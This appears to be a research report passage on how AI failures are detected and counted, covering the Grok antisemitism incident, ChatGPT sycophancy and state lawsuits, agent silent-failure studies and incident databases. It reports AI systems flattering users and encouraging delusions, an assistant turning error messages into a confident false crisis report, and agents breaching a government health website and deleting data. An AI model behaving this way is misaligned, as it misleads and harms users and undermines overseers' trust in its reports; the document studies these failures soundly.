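The shortest incident involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, which posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler in July 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 that had accidentally restored old instructions, changing how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

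xAI said that old code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. It also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). But Maginative quotes a post in which Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

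The two explanations may answer different questions. The instructions explain why Grok's behaviour changed on July 7, since the model itself apparently hadn't changed, but not why the model responded to them as it did. Running the same instructions with other models would help separate the two causes, though xAI's explanation doesn't describe such a test.

xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published Grok's new system prompt. A week after the incident it was adjusting its prompts again. Willison describes a new rule that Grok's answers must not rely on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. Another was meant to stop Grok from giving its surname as Hitler, and told it not to trust what other people wrote about it online. The publicity about the first failure may therefore have contributed to the second.

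### How quickly the companies noticed

The three incidents differed in almost every respect that affects the number of bad answers:

| | ChatGPT (April 2025) | Claude (August–September 2025) | Grok (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Retraining that combined several changes | Three bugs in the software running the models | Old instructions restored by mistake, according to xAI |
| Reach | Everyone using the default model | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests for the routing bug | No published share, but anyone on X could read the posts |
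| Time before the company responded | About three days | About three weeks | At most 16 hours |
| Fix | New instructions, then a rollback of about 24 hours | Corrected code and rollbacks, completed over about two weeks | Bot disabled, old code removed |

In these cases, the delay was shortest when the failure was offensive and public, and longest when it was intermittent and private. Three incidents are too few to establish a rule, especially since companies publish such accounts mainly when users have already noticed a problem.

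Users helped reveal the problem each time, so a company needs a way to connect their complaints to its changes. Anthropic saw complaints rise sharply on August 29 but didn't immediately link them to the routine change it had made that day. OpenAI could make this connection more easily because it had just replaced the model for everyone.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence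 that OpenAI manipulated users into dependence.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are closer to one set of claims than to eight independent ones. The suits also cover much more than the April 2025 update, which was in use for only a few days.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that monitors children's media, said that some of that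 version's protections don't work as intended.

OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average gives little information about the users most at risk. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

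### Why a company's account can't settle the harm

OpenAI's account of the April update explains how the model's behaviour changed but doesn't measure what happened to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. They found nearly 50 cases, not limited to the April update, of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases are a reason to investigate, but they can't show how many crises ChatGPT caused, since some of those people might have become ill anyway.

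After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many of its hundreds of millions of users would have such symptoms even if it had no effect.

A user trial could provide the missing comparison by giving different versions to similar groups of people. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of distress with the old version, and a new version raises that figure by half. A trial with about 110,000 users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI would have to record distress as well as ratings and return visits, and a trial lasting days could still miss effects that take months to appear.

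Outside experiments suggest that the average effect of sycophancy on ordinary decisions may be small. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions about investments, donations and other matters, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who hadn't used the chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected them to move further apart.

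A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, so there may be a limit to how much flattery improves a chatbot's results in user trials. However, Conlon and Schwardmann measured averages over brief conversations. Their results can't rule out serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

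OpenAI holds the conversations needed to study those people, but it has a financial interest in the findings, particularly while it faces lawsuits. Outsiders can't check its published figures without those records. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena in June 2026 on behalf of 42 states. That investigation could produce evidence that OpenAI has not published.

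## Practitioner surveys and incident databases

Case reports describe a few failures closely. Researchers have also surveyed people who run AI systems, and databases list thousands of published incidents. These sources cover many more systems and better show what goes wrong and who notices. They still don't give a failure rate, because they rarely include how much people used the systems that failed.

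### What practitioners say goes wrong

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people who work with such systems. The researchers recruited 63 through LinkedIn and X, mostly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. More than three-quarters lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer. The respondents aren't a random sample of the industry, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

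Seventy percent of respondents had encountered problems in a live system. The researchers sorted these problems into seven themes. Model performance was the largest at 38%, followed by slow responses (25%), infrastructure (14%), security and privacy (11%) and fairness (8%). These are probably shares of the problems described rather than of respondents, since the seven figures add up to 100%. The performance problems included distribution shift, bad data and untested corner cases. Slow responses and overloaded infrastructure, which also affect ordinary software, together made up about as large a share as model performance.

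About 77% of respondents monitored their systems. Most of those who did used automated tools, but 19% of all respondents monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues summarise, found that most models in use had no monitoring. Both results could be right, since a practitioner who monitors one model may have several others that nobody monitors.

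About three-quarters of the respondents who monitored had encountered problems, compared with slightly under half of those who didn't. Some who didn't monitor may have missed their problems, and some who did may have started only after something went wrong. Monitoring itself is unlikely to cause problems. Only about 20 respondents didn't monitor, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The survey also asked how long it took to find and fix a problem. Of those who answered, 60% said two days or less and 12% said more than a week. These answers combine the time taken to notice a problem with the time taken to stop it, and they cover only problems that somebody eventually found. They would not have included a fault like the bias in Optum's software, which hospitals used for years without noticing it.

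### Twenty-two hidden failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a single system in much more detail, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries through messaging apps. Wu, an independent researcher, included all 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026, that reached live use, went unnoticed by the automated checks for a time, and received a full written analysis.

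A person looking at the output noticed about 70% of the hidden incidents, for example because a daily summary seemed shallow or never arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. Wu acknowledges that this is partly a selection effect, because a fault that the tests caught would never have become a hidden incident.

The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, a backup kept failing because the operating system denied it access to a disk. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate. They returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

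In four incidents, the system produced believable but false text instead of an error message. In one, a bug caused the system to store error messages in place of material for a summary. The language model turned these messages into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, and the owner received the analysis as a routine update. Such failures are especially hard to notice because the output looks like a successful result.

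Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's regular audit could not have fully prevented any of them, although it might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit had no check for that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents. Wu concludes that audits are good at stopping known failures from returning but don't predict new ones.

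That conclusion is plausible, but the zero is weak evidence for it. Wu counted an incident only if the automated checks had missed it, so a problem the audit caught in time couldn't have been among the 15. A fair test would also count the faults the audit stopped before they did harm.

In an October follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tested the same idea in a better way, using a program that read the assistant's output as a user would. The program caught all six test cases based on known patterns and none of the four based on new ones. With four new cases, the true detection rate for new patterns could be as high as 53%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. By then Wu had labelled 24 incidents, and 16 had left no text that such a program could have recognised as wrong. The program raised no alarms during 12 days of live use, so Wu couldn't calculate what share of its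 alarms were correct.

Both papers describe one system, studied by the person who designed, owns and operates it. Anthropic's Claude helped build the system, write the incident analyses and draft the papers, and no independent person classified the incidents. The system has an unusually attentive user, which may be why a person noticed so many of the failures. Wu presents the 70% as evidence that a person can outperform a large set of automated checks, but doesn't claim that the share would be similar elsewhere.

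*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 verified public incidents across many organisations. Of these, 53% were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The figure depends heavily on the definitions. One of the six categories of failure counts as silent by definition, and Bajaj describes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an AI failure, although it was ordinary software.

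### How the main databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether to accept it. The database's guide requires them to check that the report concerns a specific event, that the harm would not have happened without the AI, and that it was more than ordinary friction. They must also avoid counting a later article or lawsuit about the same event as a new one.

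The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find cases in the news and AI to summarise and label them. It counts both incidents, in which harm has occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Of 16 entries from November 9 and 10, 2026, six were hazards. One was a forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, and another was Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components.

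| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How cases enter | People submit reports and editors review them | Software scans the news |
| What counts | Harms and near harms | Harms and plausible future harms |
| Latest figure | Highest incident number 1828 (mid-November 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 10, 2026) |

The OECD's total is about ten times as large, mainly because of how it finds and defines cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. The OECD's own total has also varied, from about 17,629 when its newest entry was from September 14 to about 17,048 when its newest entry was from September 16. The AI Incident Database's highest incident number isn't an exact count of incidents, since editors may merge or remove entries. The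 database counts reports separately, and had 6,173 of them by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). That is roughly four reports per incident.

In many incidents, the model didn't malfunction. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classed 64 of the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 as scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual images. In most of these, the AI probably did what its user wanted. Another 18 involved robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 11 involved agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

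Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Two scams that used fake pictures of missing dogs have one entry each, as does an incident in which Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed recording similar events from the same system as "variants" of one incident. This keeps the database manageable but makes its incident count even less useful as a measure of harm.

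### Why a rising count doesn't show a rising failure rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new incidents, and the following roundup covers 108. By May to July 2026 the figure was 148, an increase of 47% from the first period. Nobody has measured how much use grew in that time, or how the share of failures recorded changed. The implied failure rate depends entirely on what one assumes about them:

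| Use of AI | Share of failures recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 47% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 27% |
| Up 20% | Up 50% | Down 19% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 47% |

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had hundreds of millions of weekly users within a few years, so use may well have grown faster than the number of incidents.

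The share of failures that gets recorded changes for reasons unrelated to AI. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched local news for earlier cases. Without those 15, the increase would have been 32% instead of 47%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Editors also add old cases, so the figures for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

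Press attention also affects incident data. The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall because journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems fail.

Changes in disclosure can have a much larger effect. In September 2026, the known number of security incidents involving AI agents rose within days from "dozens" at OpenAI to tens of thousands across several companies, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Agents can't have become hundreds of times more dangerous in a few days, so the jump must come mainly from changes in what the companies had found, counted or disclosed. Australia also plans to require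 rapid reporting of AI incidents, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website, and its count will probably rise when the rule takes effect, even if agents become safer.

### What aviation and robotaxis do differently

Airlines have to report accidents, and authorities know how far passengers fly, so safety researchers can calculate deaths per passenger mile. That rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which takes aviation as its model. If passenger miles had grown tenfold over that period, deaths would have fallen only about eightfold, and the raw count would greatly understate the improvement.

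US robotaxi companies also have to report crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage, so readers can judge its crash count against the distance driven. Its figures imply about 180 injury crashes by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The reporting duty doesn't cover faults that cause no crashes, such as the school-bus fault.

Miles are a good measure of use for cars, but the right measure is less obvious for other AI systems. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks, each with 100 commands, and deletes a customer's data once. It has failed once in 10,000 tasks, or once in a million commands. Tasks are probably the better measure for a customer deciding whether to use the agent, while commands may be more useful to an engineer comparing two versions. A database could use either, as long as it specified which.

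A duty to report would also have to cover failures the developer can't see. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. This combination suits AI well, because users were often the first to notice the chatbot failures of 2025. But only the mandatory reports could produce a reliable failure rate, since the number of voluntary reports depends on how many people choose to report.

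### Using companies' tallies as leads

Companies that sell AI services publish their own counts of agent failures. Digital Applied's *AI Incidents H1 2026 Retrospective* (2026), for example, ranks the causes of more than 50 public incidents in the first half of 2026, though the company published it on May 15, six weeks before that period ended. Such a list can help researchers find cases, but its totals and rankings depend on which cases the company found and how it classified them.

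The original documents may not support a database entry. Newsroom America carried a report about an incident tracker that listed a court case as an AI failure, although the lawyer had denied using AI for the passage in question and the court had not established that AI was responsible. Accounts of other incidents change as more evidence appears, as when Railway disputed parts of Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion. Researchers should look up the court ruling, the company's explanation or the user's own report before citing a case. They should also check whether several tallies count the same event.

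MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by risk and severity, which makes them easier to compare. The press reports behind the cases still need to be checked, because if a report is wrong, the classification will be wrong.

### What a useful database would record

Five additional facts would make an incident record much more useful. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, one of the better documented cases, shows how many of them are usually available:

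| Fact to record | What it is for | ChatGPT's April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Calculating a failure rate | About 500 million weekly users, but no published number of conversations |
| Number of people affected | Judging the size of the harm | Unknown |
| Detection delay | Finding weak monitoring | About three days |
| Time to stop | Finding slow responses | About two days, including the rollback |
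| Whether the failure was already known | Separating repeats from new kinds of failure | Yes, but OpenAI had no launch test for it |

The two missing figures are the ones needed to work out how often the update gave harmful answers and to how many people.

Wu argues that every record of a silent failure should include how long it lasted and who noticed it. Existing databases only approximate the duration. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* includes a chart of "reporting lag", the time between an incident and the first published report. A company might discover a fault within an hour but keep it private for a year, so a long reporting lag doesn't necessarily mean the fault went undetected for long.

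In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in which its agents had gone wrong, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The company needs better monitoring if most of that delay came before it noticed the incidents, whereas regulators need a deadline for disclosure if most of it came afterwards. A record with separate dates for the first harmful event, its discovery, the fix and the public report would distinguish slow discovery from slow disclosure.

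Companies may be reluctant to publish exact usage figures, but they could give them to a regulator and publish a range. They can also report the share of uses affected by a failure, as Anthropic did for its routing bug.
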